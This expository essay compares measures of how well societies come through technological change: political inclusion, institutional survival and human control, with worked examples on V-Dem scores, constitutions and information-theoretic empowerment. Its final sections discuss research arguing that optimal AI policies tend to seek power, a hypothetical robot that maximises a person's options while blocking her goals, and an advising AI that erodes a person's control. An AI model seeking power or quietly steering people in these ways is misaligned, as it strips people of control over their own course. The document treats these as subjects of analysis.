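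A machine can raise average output per worker without giving employers a reason to hire anyone else. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and a mill with new looms makes 120 yards with two. Average output rises from 10 yards per weaver to 60, but a third weaver would have no loom to run, so the owner does not have to offer higher wages to attract one. Even employers who want more workers can keep most of the gains if their workers cannot leave, strike or vote.

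Medieval lords and abbeys owned many of the mills and made their tenants pay to use them. In 1191 a clergyman called Herbert built his own windmill near Bury St Edmunds, arguing that the wind should be free to everyone. The abbot sent men to destroy it, but Herbert pulled it down before they arrived. The windmill saved labour, but the abbot had the power to decide who benefited.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that unions and wider voting rights, including those that followed Britain's Reform Acts, helped workers win a share of the gains from industry. If they are right, a society that handles a technology badly at first can still recover, provided its people have a say in government. A society with rising output and long lives but no political inclusion has to rely on its rulers' goodwill.

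Some of the best evidence that political inclusion improves other outcomes concerns health. American states gave women the vote at different dates, so the economist Grant Miller could compare child deaths before and after each change. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he found that local spending on public health rose soon after women could vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, so a general rise in living standards is a less likely explanation.

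Voters can also ignore people who have no vote. In the United States before the Civil War, most white men could vote while slavery expanded. A measure of inclusion therefore has to cover everyone a government rules, including those the law does not recognise as citizens.

### Participation and contestation

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl distinguished two dimensions of inclusion. Participation is the share of adults who have the right to take part in politics, above all by voting. Contestation is how freely people can oppose the government by forming parties, publishing criticism and competing for office. Dahl used the word "polyarchies" for real countries that do well on both dimensions, and reserved "democracy" for an ideal in which government responds fully to all its citizens.

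A country can do well on one dimension and badly on the other. South Africa before 1994 had competitive elections among its white minority but denied most of its people a vote. In many one-party states every adult could vote, but only for the party's candidates.

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project that turns Dahl's idea into numbers. Researchers and other specialists score features of each country's politics, such as press censorship and election violence, with typically five or more experts per feature, according to V-Dem's statement on its latest data. The project combines the scores into an Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has five components:

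- O, whether the people in office were elected
- C, how clean the elections are
- A, freedom of association, including the freedom to form parties
- S, suffrage, the share of adults with the legal right to vote
- E, freedom of expression and the media

Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* reproduces the formula from V-Dem's codebook:

Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

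Every component is necessary in the first half, because a zero for any of them makes the product zero. The second half is a weighted average, so a country gets some credit for a free press even if it holds no elections. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) retains both halves.

The table applies the formula to four invented countries. All score 0.9 for elected officials. Clean elections, association and expression each score 0.1 where contestation is weak and 0.9 where it is strong.

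| | One adult in ten can vote | Every adult can vote |
|---|---|---|
| Weak contestation | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Strong contestation | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Giving everyone the vote adds 0.35 to the index where contestation is strong, but only 0.06 where it is weak. That seems reasonable, since a vote gives people little influence without a choice of candidates. But the country that denies the vote to nine in ten adults also scores far higher than the one where everybody votes and nobody can oppose the government, a ranking the excluded adults might well disagree with.

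For this reason, it is better to report inclusion and contestation separately as well as the combined index. Researchers have done so for recent decades. *Replicating and extending the UD scores*, a guide to software for combining democracy measures, includes separate estimates of each dimension by Coppedge, Alvarez and Maldonado (2008).

V-Dem's data start in 1789, so the index covers much of the industrial era. Historians can look up who could legally vote in 1830, but it is harder to judge how freely newspapers could criticise a minister that year. V-Dem's experts also tend to disagree more about earlier periods.

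### The latest V-Dem figures

Estimates of how far democracy has declined depend partly on how researchers average countries' scores. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) mostly use V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the electoral index with measures of checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. Weighted by population, the world average is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level. If every country counts equally, the average is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and back to its 1995 level. They estimate that 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies.

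Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators dispute the report's tone in a commentary at the back. They trust the data but consider some conclusions overstated, partly because a few large countries, such as India and the United States, can drive a population-weighted average. They point out that the average electoral score with countries counted equally barely moved, from 0.485 in 2024 to 0.483 in 2025. Both averages are legitimate, since the weighted one describes the experience of the average person and the unweighted one shows how widespread the decline is among governments.

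The United States had the largest fall in 2025, when its electoral score dropped from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem gives a range of 0.69 to 0.79 for the new score. V-Dem's experts assess the conduct of elections only in election years, so that part of the 2025 score is still based on the 2024 election, which limits how far the score could fall.

The paper also breaks the electoral index into its components. Changes in suffrage have not caused the recent global decline, and elections have remained about as clean as before in the countries that hold them. Freedom of expression and association fell first, mostly under elected governments, and then coups in countries such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar removed elected officials altogether. Measuring inclusion only by the right to vote would have missed most of the decline.

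### Why rulers extended the vote

Whether inclusion can survive another transition depends on why rulers granted it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer one explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a depression or after a defeat in war. The elite can avert revolution by redistributing income, but the poor know that it can stop once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of continued redistribution credible, because they can then set the level themselves.

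Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to the poor, and they value a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now. Permanent redistribution is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 to them, while a revolution would be worth 50 after its costs. The poor threaten revolution this year, and the chance of a threat in each later year is q. If the elite pays only when threatened, its payments are worth 10 + 90q to the poor.

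If a threat comes on average once in ten years, q is 0.1 and the payments are worth 19. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite has to offer the vote, which is worth 100. If a threat comes on average every other year, q is 0.5 and the payments are worth 55, which is enough for the elite to prevent a revolution without extending the vote. A group that can often threaten the elite may therefore get money instead of political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain imperial Germany, which had a strong socialist movement and early social insurance but no parliamentary control of the government.

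The elite can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that repression is more tempting in very unequal societies, where the rich would lose more under majority rule. A technology that concentrates wealth could therefore give the poor more reason to demand power and make rulers less willing to share it.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen test the threat explanation in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using data on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measure the threat by revolutionary events in other countries, since people may riot at home because they expect reform. They find that governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events abroad. This is good evidence that fear mattered for some reforms. Fear explains votes for women less well, since few governments expected women to start a revolution.

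Another explanation is that states needed their people's money and military service. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argues that European rulers bargained with their subjects to pay for wars and fill their armies. Merchants could hide their money or move it abroad, so a king could tax them more easily if he gave them a say in how he spent the revenue. But the state's need produced rights only where people could withhold what it needed. Russian rulers raised huge armies by working through landlords who controlled the peasants, and conceded much less.

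The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a similar bargain over taxes in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers twenty countries over two centuries. Governments raised top tax rates most when they conscripted large armies for the world wars. Scheve and Stasavage explain the increases as compensation, because it seemed unfair to make ordinary men fight while the rich stayed home and profited. After Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, campaigners likewise argued that men who had to carry a rifle should have a vote. Most Swedish men gained one in 1909.

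Scheve and Stasavage also found little sign that universal suffrage alone led to high taxes on the rich. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor want the vote because it brings redistribution. A defender of the model could answer that voters may redistribute in other ways, such as schools, pensions and labour laws.

The need for soldiers depends on technology too. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage study thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible by moving and supplying troops, and that guided missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. If governments gave people the vote partly because they needed soldiers, these weapons have removed one of the reasons. Yet many democracies ended conscription in the late twentieth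 century and kept universal suffrage. Once people have political rights, they can use them to defend those rights, at least for several decades after governments stop needing them as soldiers.

### States that do not need their citizens' taxes

Oil-producing countries let researchers study what happens when a government can fund itself without taxing its people. In *The Rentier State* (1987), Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea that such governments have less reason to share power. Rent here means income from owning a resource, such as an oil field, rather than from productive work. Foreign buyers supply the income from oil, few citizens help to earn it, and most of it goes straight to the government.

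Luciani distinguished "production states", which have to tax their own economies, from "allocation states", which get more than 40 per cent of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and mainly decide how to spend it. An allocation state can provide jobs, subsidies and hospitals while taxing people lightly. Its citizens may be well off, but they cannot pressure it by refusing to pay taxes. Several Gulf monarchies are rich, but Nord and colleagues place them among the world's most autocratic countries.

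Michael Ross tested the thesis statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

When Ross looked for the reasons, he found some support for the tax explanation, because governments that relied less on taxes tended to be less democratic. But oil states also spent more on their armed forces, which could help them repress opponents, and fewer of their people moved into the industrial and service jobs that often help workers organise. His results suggest that oil harms democracy, but they do not show that untaxed revenue is the only cause.

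Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that countries with and without oil differ in other ways. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, so its dependence on oil may be a result of bad government rather than a cause. To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They also compared each country with similar ones that lacked resources. They found no general harm to democracy, and in some tests resource income seemed to help. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958 when it was already a major oil exporter.

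Their design deals better with lasting differences between countries, but it also covers long periods when governments did not receive most of the oil money. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross point out that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries, mainly in the 1970s. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that, after about 1980, oil made it harder for autocracies to become democratic. Beblawi and Luciani's thesis is about government revenue, so the later period tests it more fairly, though that period is short and includes the end of the Cold War.

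There is stronger evidence that oil revenue helps existing autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was democratic long before it found oil, and in 2025 it had the third-highest liberal democracy score in the world. Whether a country was already democratic would also matter if its government came to live on revenue from AI. Norway's example is encouraging, but its government still taxes incomes and spending heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

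### Whether formal rights measure influence

Even where everyone can vote and elections are fair, some people may have much more influence than others. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this for the United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median and at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups, then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

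When Gilens and Page considered average citizens alone, policies that more of them supported were more likely to pass. But when they included average citizens, affluent people and interest groups in the same statistical model, the influence of average citizens almost disappeared, while the other two groups each had a substantial effect. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

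But average and affluent people mostly wanted the same things, and critics have focused on this. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien report that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and average people 47 per cent. That is a much smaller advantage than most readers of Gilens and Page would expect.

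The overlap also makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence statistically. Support among average and affluent people had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to show that a model like Gilens and Page's can seriously underestimate the influence of average citizens under these conditions. Together, the three groups' preferences explained less than a tenth of the variation in which policies passed.

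Gilens and Page reply that people can get what they want without having influence. If average citizens succeed only because affluent people happen to agree with them, they have what the paper calls "democracy by coincidence". The distinction matters during a transition because a new technology can divide interests that used to coincide. Owners and workers may both want cheap electricity, but they are less likely to agree about a machine that replaces the workers.

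The critics have shown that the study cannot establish that average Americans have no influence, but they have not shown that influence is equal. The study also covers only policies included in surveys, so it misses ideas that never reached the public agenda. Voting rights and fair elections are therefore better evidence that people have a way to influence policy than that they succeed.

For most earlier transitions, researchers cannot repeat Gilens and Page's test, because representative opinion polls began only in the 1930s. They can still check whether spending and laws changed after a group gained the vote, as Miller did with child health. They can also trace what petitioners, strikers and parties demanded and how often governments gave way, although those records contain little about people who never organised.

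## Survival of institutions as the measure

Political rights are of little use once the courts, parliaments and officials that uphold them have collapsed. Some political scientists therefore judge a society in upheaval by whether its institutions last. Samuel Huntington made the best-known case for this in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He expected rapid change to bring riots and coups unless political institutions kept up with it. Many of his colleagues believed in modernisation theory, which held that newly independent countries would acquire economic growth, education and stable democracy together. In *Samuel Huntington's Legacy* (2011), Francis Fukuyama credits Huntington with destroying that theory.

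Huntington's reasoning starts with people who leave their villages, learn to read and hear about better lives elsewhere. If the economy cannot yet give them those lives, they become frustrated, and if they cannot get ahead by moving or changing jobs, they turn to politics. Whether they vote or riot depends largely on whether there are parties and assemblies able to take them in. He summarised this in three ratios:

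- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the last ratio shows why the speed of change worried him. If participation doubles, instability stays the same when institutions also become twice as strong, but rises by two thirds when they become only a fifth stronger.

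Huntington thought that strong institutions were adaptable, and he judged adaptability by their histories. An adaptable institution has lasted a long time, has replaced its leaders peacefully, preferably with people from a younger generation, and has outlived its original function. A nationalist party that has won independence, for example, has to learn to govern. These signs are useful for studying past centuries, because founding dates and lists of office-holders often survive where income figures do not.

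Lasting institutions can also keep long-term promises. A worker who pays into a pension for forty years, or a company that builds a railway, needs to know that the same rules will apply decades later. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, report that between 1970 and 2000 foreign investment averaged $1.54 billion a year under constitutions that lasted more than 17 years, and $0.38 billion under shorter-lived ones. They warn that this doesn't show causation. Rich and peaceful countries probably attract more investment and have less reason to replace their constitutions.

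The argument most relevant to new technologies is that surviving institutions can correct mistakes. If nobody can predict a technology's social effects, a government's first response will often be wrong. A country whose parliament still meets in ten years can repeal a bad factory law without having to rebuild the parliament first. Elkins and colleagues add that people gradually learn what a constitution requires, which makes it easier for them to agree that a ruler has broken it and to act together.

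### State, constitution, office and function

A state can outlast its constitution, and an office such as king can survive without keeping its function. Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974. The state and the monarchy continued, but the king's formal role in choosing the prime minister passed to the speaker of parliament.

The survival of a constitution is a poor guide to the survival of other institutions. Chileans returned to democracy but kept, in heavily amended form, the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980. Dominicans had written 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly under authoritarian governments that differed little from one another. Anyone who uses institutional survival as the measure therefore has to specify which institution they mean and what counts as its survival.

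### How long states and constitutions last

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) examines countries that have lost control of their foreign policy to another state since 1816. About half the countries that existed in 1816 are now gone, but conquerors have rarely eliminated a state since 1945. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to disappear. A country could build excellent railways and schools and still disappear because of its location. State survival is therefore weak evidence of how well a society handled a technology, particularly after 1945, when even badly governed states mostly survived.

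Constitutions end much more often. Elkins and colleagues identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. They counted a system as ending when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment rules. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent lasted to 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years.

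Technology can make a constitution out of date. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Elkins and colleagues expected rigid constitutions to do worse when technology or other conditions changed quickly, and their results fit this. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was fairly hard to amend. Coups roughly doubled the risk of replacement, but over half of constitutions survived major shocks.

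However, when a constitution is easy to amend, a ruler can change what it does while keeping its name. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions so that they could run again. Hugo Chávez could not get the amendments he wanted in Venezuela, so he replaced the constitution in 1999 and extended the presidential term. In the data, the first three constitutions count as surviving and Venezuela's as ending, although all four presidents gained the chance to stay longer.

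For earlier centuries, the largest study is *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. They used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of death changes with age, on 324 premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. They found a similar pattern among 291 polities in Seshat, a separate historical database. Co-author Luke Kemp writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* that the pattern also held when they excluded dynasties, which often end in succession disputes.

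An "ending" in these data can be anything from a coup to the loss of government and writing. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the dates follow common expert opinion, and experts seldom define what ends a state. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending. Historians also disagree about whether the Byzantine Empire ended in 1453, in 1204 or with its losses in the seventh century. Scheffer and colleagues used both early and late estimates, which accounts for uncertain dates but not for the mixture of coups and collapses.

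### Whether age is a sign of strength

Huntington believed that the longer an institution had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes a stronger version from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which every year a human project survives adds to the time it is likely to last. Scheffer and colleagues' results count against both claims, at least for a premodern state's first two centuries. An earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age.

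Constitutions fit Huntington's view better. Elkins and colleagues conclude that the risk of replacement mostly declines with age, although it peaks at around 10 years and again at around 35. But a group's average risk can decline without any of its members becoming stronger. Suppose 100 fragile constitutions each have a 50 per cent chance of ending in any decade, and 100 sturdy ones have a 10 per cent chance. In the first decade, 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent, end. After twenty years, 25 fragile and 81 sturdy ones remain, and about 19 per cent of those end in the next decade. The average risk has fallen only because most of the fragile constitutions have ended.

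Age may even be a disadvantage when the challenge is new. *The mortality of companies* describes the argument that older firms become efficient by specialising, which leaves them more exposed to unfamiliar shocks. An institution's age shows that it coped with past challenges, but a new technology may not resemble them. In 1968 Huntington grouped the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as countries whose governments really governed, but the Soviet Union broke up 23 years later.

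### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while overlooking those that did not. It can affect any historical measure, but it affects institutional survival most because an institution's survival influences whether historians can see it at all. A parish register may be equally likely to survive whether the parishioners lived to 35 or 45. But a parliament that lasts pays clerks to look after its archive and often commissions its own history. If an invader abolishes the parliament, nobody may have a reason to keep its papers.

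Suppose 100 kingdoms adopt gunpowder, and 40 of them still exist a century later. Usable records remain for 90 per cent of the surviving kingdoms but only 20 per cent of the others. A historian will find 36 survivors and 12 failures, and conclude that 75 per cent of kingdoms survived the change, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The historian could correct the error by dividing 36 by 0.9 and 12 by 0.2, but that requires knowing how many kingdoms left no usable records.

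Even a careful dataset can have this bias. Kemp left out 30 polities, including Minoan Crete, the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. These exclusions are reasonable, but they favour states with well-documented beginnings and ends. Historians may also have missed many states that lasted only a few years. If so, young states were less safe than they appear, and some of the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found as states aged may come from these missing states.

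Records can also make collapse look worse than it was for most people. *The people's history of collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that historians have relied on records left by emperors, nobles and the literate, who had the most to lose. A peasant who stopped paying taxes to a fallen empire might have described its collapse more favorably.

The best protection against survivorship bias is to start with every institution that existed at the beginning of a period, as Elkins and colleagues tried to do by listing all constitutions since 1789. Only 192 of their 792 were still in force in 2006. Someone who studied just those would miss the 600 that governments had replaced or suspended, and might mistake features common to all constitutions for the reasons some last. Even with a full list, researchers need to allow for young institutions. The Local reports Ginsburg and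 Melton's finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, but many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

### Harmful, replaced and hollow institutions

Even a complete record of which institutions survived would not show whether their survival was good. Slavery lasted through decades of rapid growth in the American cotton trade, and nobody would call its survival successful adaptation. Kemp describes many premodern states as predatory. By one estimate he cites, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Some communities prospered after their states collapsed.

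Huntington argued that people can have order without liberty, but not liberty without order, because a government has to exist before anyone can limit its power. This is a strong argument against letting a country fall into civil war, but a much weaker defence of any particular institution, since a society can abolish slavery and still have courts and police. Institutional survival is therefore most useful for identifying disasters. A general breakdown of government is good evidence that a transition went badly, but continuity alone is little evidence that it went well.

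Successful adaptation may also require people to replace an institution. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, gave the national government no power to tax. The delegates who met in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles but instead wrote a new constitution, which is still in force. Many historians likewise treat the end of the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, as the start of a successful transition. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years so that past generations would not govern later ones.

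A defender can reply that the American state survived because its people replaced the Articles, so survival is still the right measure at the level of the state. But if defenders can choose the level afterwards, they can count almost any replacement as a success. A better reply, from Elkins and colleagues, is that frequent replacement gives ambitious rulers more chances to write rules for their own benefit. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, cancelled a three-year-old constitution that would have barred his re-election the following year. Elkins and colleagues also find that stable democracies tend to have durable constitutions, though France has stayed democratic while replacing its own. Who replaced an institution, and whether the public had a say, matters more than the fact that it ended.

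The Roman Senate shows how an institution can outlast its function. Under the republic, senators supervised public spending, directed foreign policy and assigned military commands. After Augustus became the first emperor in 27 BC, he and his successors controlled the armies and most major decisions. Senators kept their titles and went on meeting in Rome for about six centuries. They even took on new work, such as trying fellow senators accused of serious crimes.

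The Roman Senate under the emperors did extremely well on Huntington's signs of adaptability, because it was old, had outlasted generations of leaders and had taken on new functions. It plainly failed his separate requirement that strong institutions be autonomous, meaning that no single person or group controls them. But autonomy is much harder to establish from the records than age, and it can be lost gradually. Augustus, for example, claimed to have restored the republic, and the official titles were consistent with that claim.

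A historian can find out who has the power to set a society's course by listing the decisions an institution used to make and checking who made them later. A record of surviving offices can't show this. For the Roman Senate, the historian would ask who appointed the generals, who controlled the money and whether senators could refuse an emperor without risking their lives. The same method would apply to elections that continued after AI had taken over most of the decisions voters once influenced.

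## Human control as the measure

The last of the five measures, human control, is whether people have the power to set their society's course. Roman senators lost that power even though they kept their offices. The best argument for using this measure is that people who can set goals for their society and achieve them can repair failures on every other measure. If a new industry pollutes the drinking water, they can find out why people are falling ill, build treatment works and make the owners pay. If wages lag behind output, they can change the tax and labour laws.

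People without control may still be rich and healthy, but only as long as whoever or whatever has control allows it. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point about freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him.

A society that can repair a failure may not do so, or may act too late. Voters may not care about a polluted river, and no later reform helps the people who have already died. Control also depends on the conditions that other measures track, since hungry and sick people have little time to organise. Measuring control shows whether a society could recover from a failure, but other measures are needed to detect the failure.

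### Winner's reverse adaptation

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the recurring idea that technology has escaped human control, though he did not think machines had wills of their own. He was concerned with large technical systems and what happens to the people who run them and depend on them.

Winner argued that people can end up adjusting their ends to fit the technology available, rather than using technology to serve ends they have already chosen. He called this "reverse adaptation". For example, an organisation that runs a large technical system may look for new missions to suit its equipment, encourage the public to want what it can supply, and influence the regulators who are supposed to direct it.

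A hospital, for example, might buy software that records the length of every appointment. Managers begin to reward doctors who see more patients because they have the figures to do so. Twenty years later, the staff may sincerely believe that a short appointment is a good one. The hospital now meets its goals more reliably than before, although nobody decided that speed mattered more than listening to patients.

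However, people can have good reasons to change their goals when their tools improve. Surgeons prized speed when their patients were awake. Once anaesthetics let patients sleep through an operation, surgeons could aim for careful work instead. To tell such a change from reverse adaptation, one can ask whether people could have kept the old goal, and whether they would approve of the change if they knew how it came about.

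### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many writers warn of losing control to AI without defining control. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who sets out to win the lottery is not in control even if she wins, because she could not do it reliably. People do not control the sunrise either, because it would happen whatever they did.

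Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change or abandon them when circumstances change.
- They need a working control loop, in which they observe their surroundings, decide what to do, act, and then observe the results.
- They need enough variety of response to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heating system fails this requirement if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it checks the temperature once a year.
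- The parts of the system must have goals that are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who try to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also want to learn the guitar.

The requirement for variety comes from Ross Ashby, a cybernetics pioneer who studied how machines and living things regulate themselves. Chin and colleagues extend it to politics. A democracy may lack variety if its elections are too far apart, or if it has no way to remove a dangerous leader between them. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A government with the money and staff to fight an epidemic still lacks effective variety if its rules stop it from using them.

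These requirements apply to individuals, organisations and humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. Yet it can sometimes notice a problem and correct it. For example, scientists found that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering.

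Chin and colleagues say humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, though they do not test this claim. They also think nobody ever has absolute control. Any plan can fail, no system can cope with every disturbance, and large organisations have to delegate. A delivery company, for example, controls whether parcels arrive without controlling how each driver turns the wheel. Anyone making a claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and over what.

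The definition is harder to apply to the past. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer unstated goals from behaviour. But if a historian infers a society's goals from what it ended up doing, every society will seem to have achieved them. A society whose people stopped wanting what they could not get would also look successful, which is Winner's worry. Historians can reduce both problems by using goals that people recorded at the time, in petitions, manifestos and laws, and by tracking the goals people gave up.

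Some experimental evidence suggests that a technology can change what people want from politics. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions, and the change lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. The users could still vote as they liked and change their minds again, so the experiment shows influence over people's goals rather than a loss of control.

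### Empowerment and the four buttons

Computer scientists have tried to measure control more precisely. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv used channel capacity, a concept from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry from one end to the other. Klyubin and his colleagues treated an agent's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received, and defined the agent's empowerment as the capacity of that channel. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that it covers both how much agents influence their surroundings and how much of that influence they can perceive.

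Researchers measure empowerment in bits, using this formula:

Empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S before the agent's action A is known. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose between actions, including at random.

A guest might find a remote control with four buttons. One turns on the lights, one heats the room, one plays music and one unlocks the door. If she presses each button equally often, the uncertainty about the result is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons turned on the lights, her empowerment would be zero. If each button worked correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise produced one of the other three effects at random, it would be about 0.64 bits.

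Suppose a woman has four labelled buttons, each with a different result, and one of them opens a door. If someone peels off the labels, her empowerment is still 2 bits, because each button still has a different result. But if she wants the door open and has one try, her chance of success falls from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) says that empowerment measures "possibility, not actual reward". *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* extends this example to an AI that gives someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't explain the buttons.

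A guest can learn what the buttons on a remote control do by trying them all, and a society can learn about a technology in the same way, provided its mistakes are reversible. If pressing the wrong button locked the remote for good, the guest could not use what she had learned. Much of the value of having options therefore comes from being able to go back and try something else, and counting the options does not measure this.

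*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can be high when people cannot achieve any of their goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which of her actions will work. The robot can block all her goals but let her flip seven switches unrelated to them. She then has eight choices at each move, counting doing nothing, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets her achieve whichever goal she likes, her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits, so a robot that tried to maximise it would give her the switches and block her goals.

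Similarly, people across a whole society might have an ever wider choice of products and entertainment while losing their say in the few decisions that matter most to them. Someone who only counted the options would wrongly conclude that people had gained control.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's measure, which is based on a person's chance of achieving each goal on a list if she tried. In its simplest form, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of those chances. With labels, the guest is certain to get whichever of the four results she wants, so the chances add up to 4 and she scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Without labels, each chance is a quarter, so they add up to 1 and she scores log₂ 1, or zero. This matches common sense much better than empowerment does, but someone has to decide which goals go on the list.

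### POWER and the advice-channel requirements

Another measure accounts for how good the available results are. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues defined POWER as roughly how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals if it always made the best choice. They used it to argue that AI systems with very different goals would often have reason to keep their options open.

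In the button example, suppose the value of each result to the guest is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of four such numbers averages 0.8, while a single one averages 0.5. The table compares the two measures with her chance of getting what she wants in one try, assuming she trusts any labels and is equally likely to want each of the four results.

| | Empowerment | POWER | Chance of success |
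|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2 bits | 0.8 | 100% |
| No labels | 2 bits | 0.8 | 25% |
| Every label wrong | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0% |
| All buttons have the same result | 0 bits | 0.5 | 25% |

POWER also doesn't account for the missing labels, because it is calculated as if the agent already knew the best choice. But without labels the guest does no better than if all four buttons had the same result, and with wrong labels she does worse.

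*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) sets out four requirements for a measure of power. Its subject is how much control a person can lose to an AI that only gives advice. Such an AI sounds safe because the person is always free to ignore it.

- The measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals are more likely, since the person already has goals of her own.
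- It should measure her ability to change what happens, not her luck in having good results available.
- It should show that the AI has no power when its advice has no effect, and as much power as if it acted directly when she always obeys.
- It should be possible to subtract one value from another to find out how much she has lost, by her own standards.

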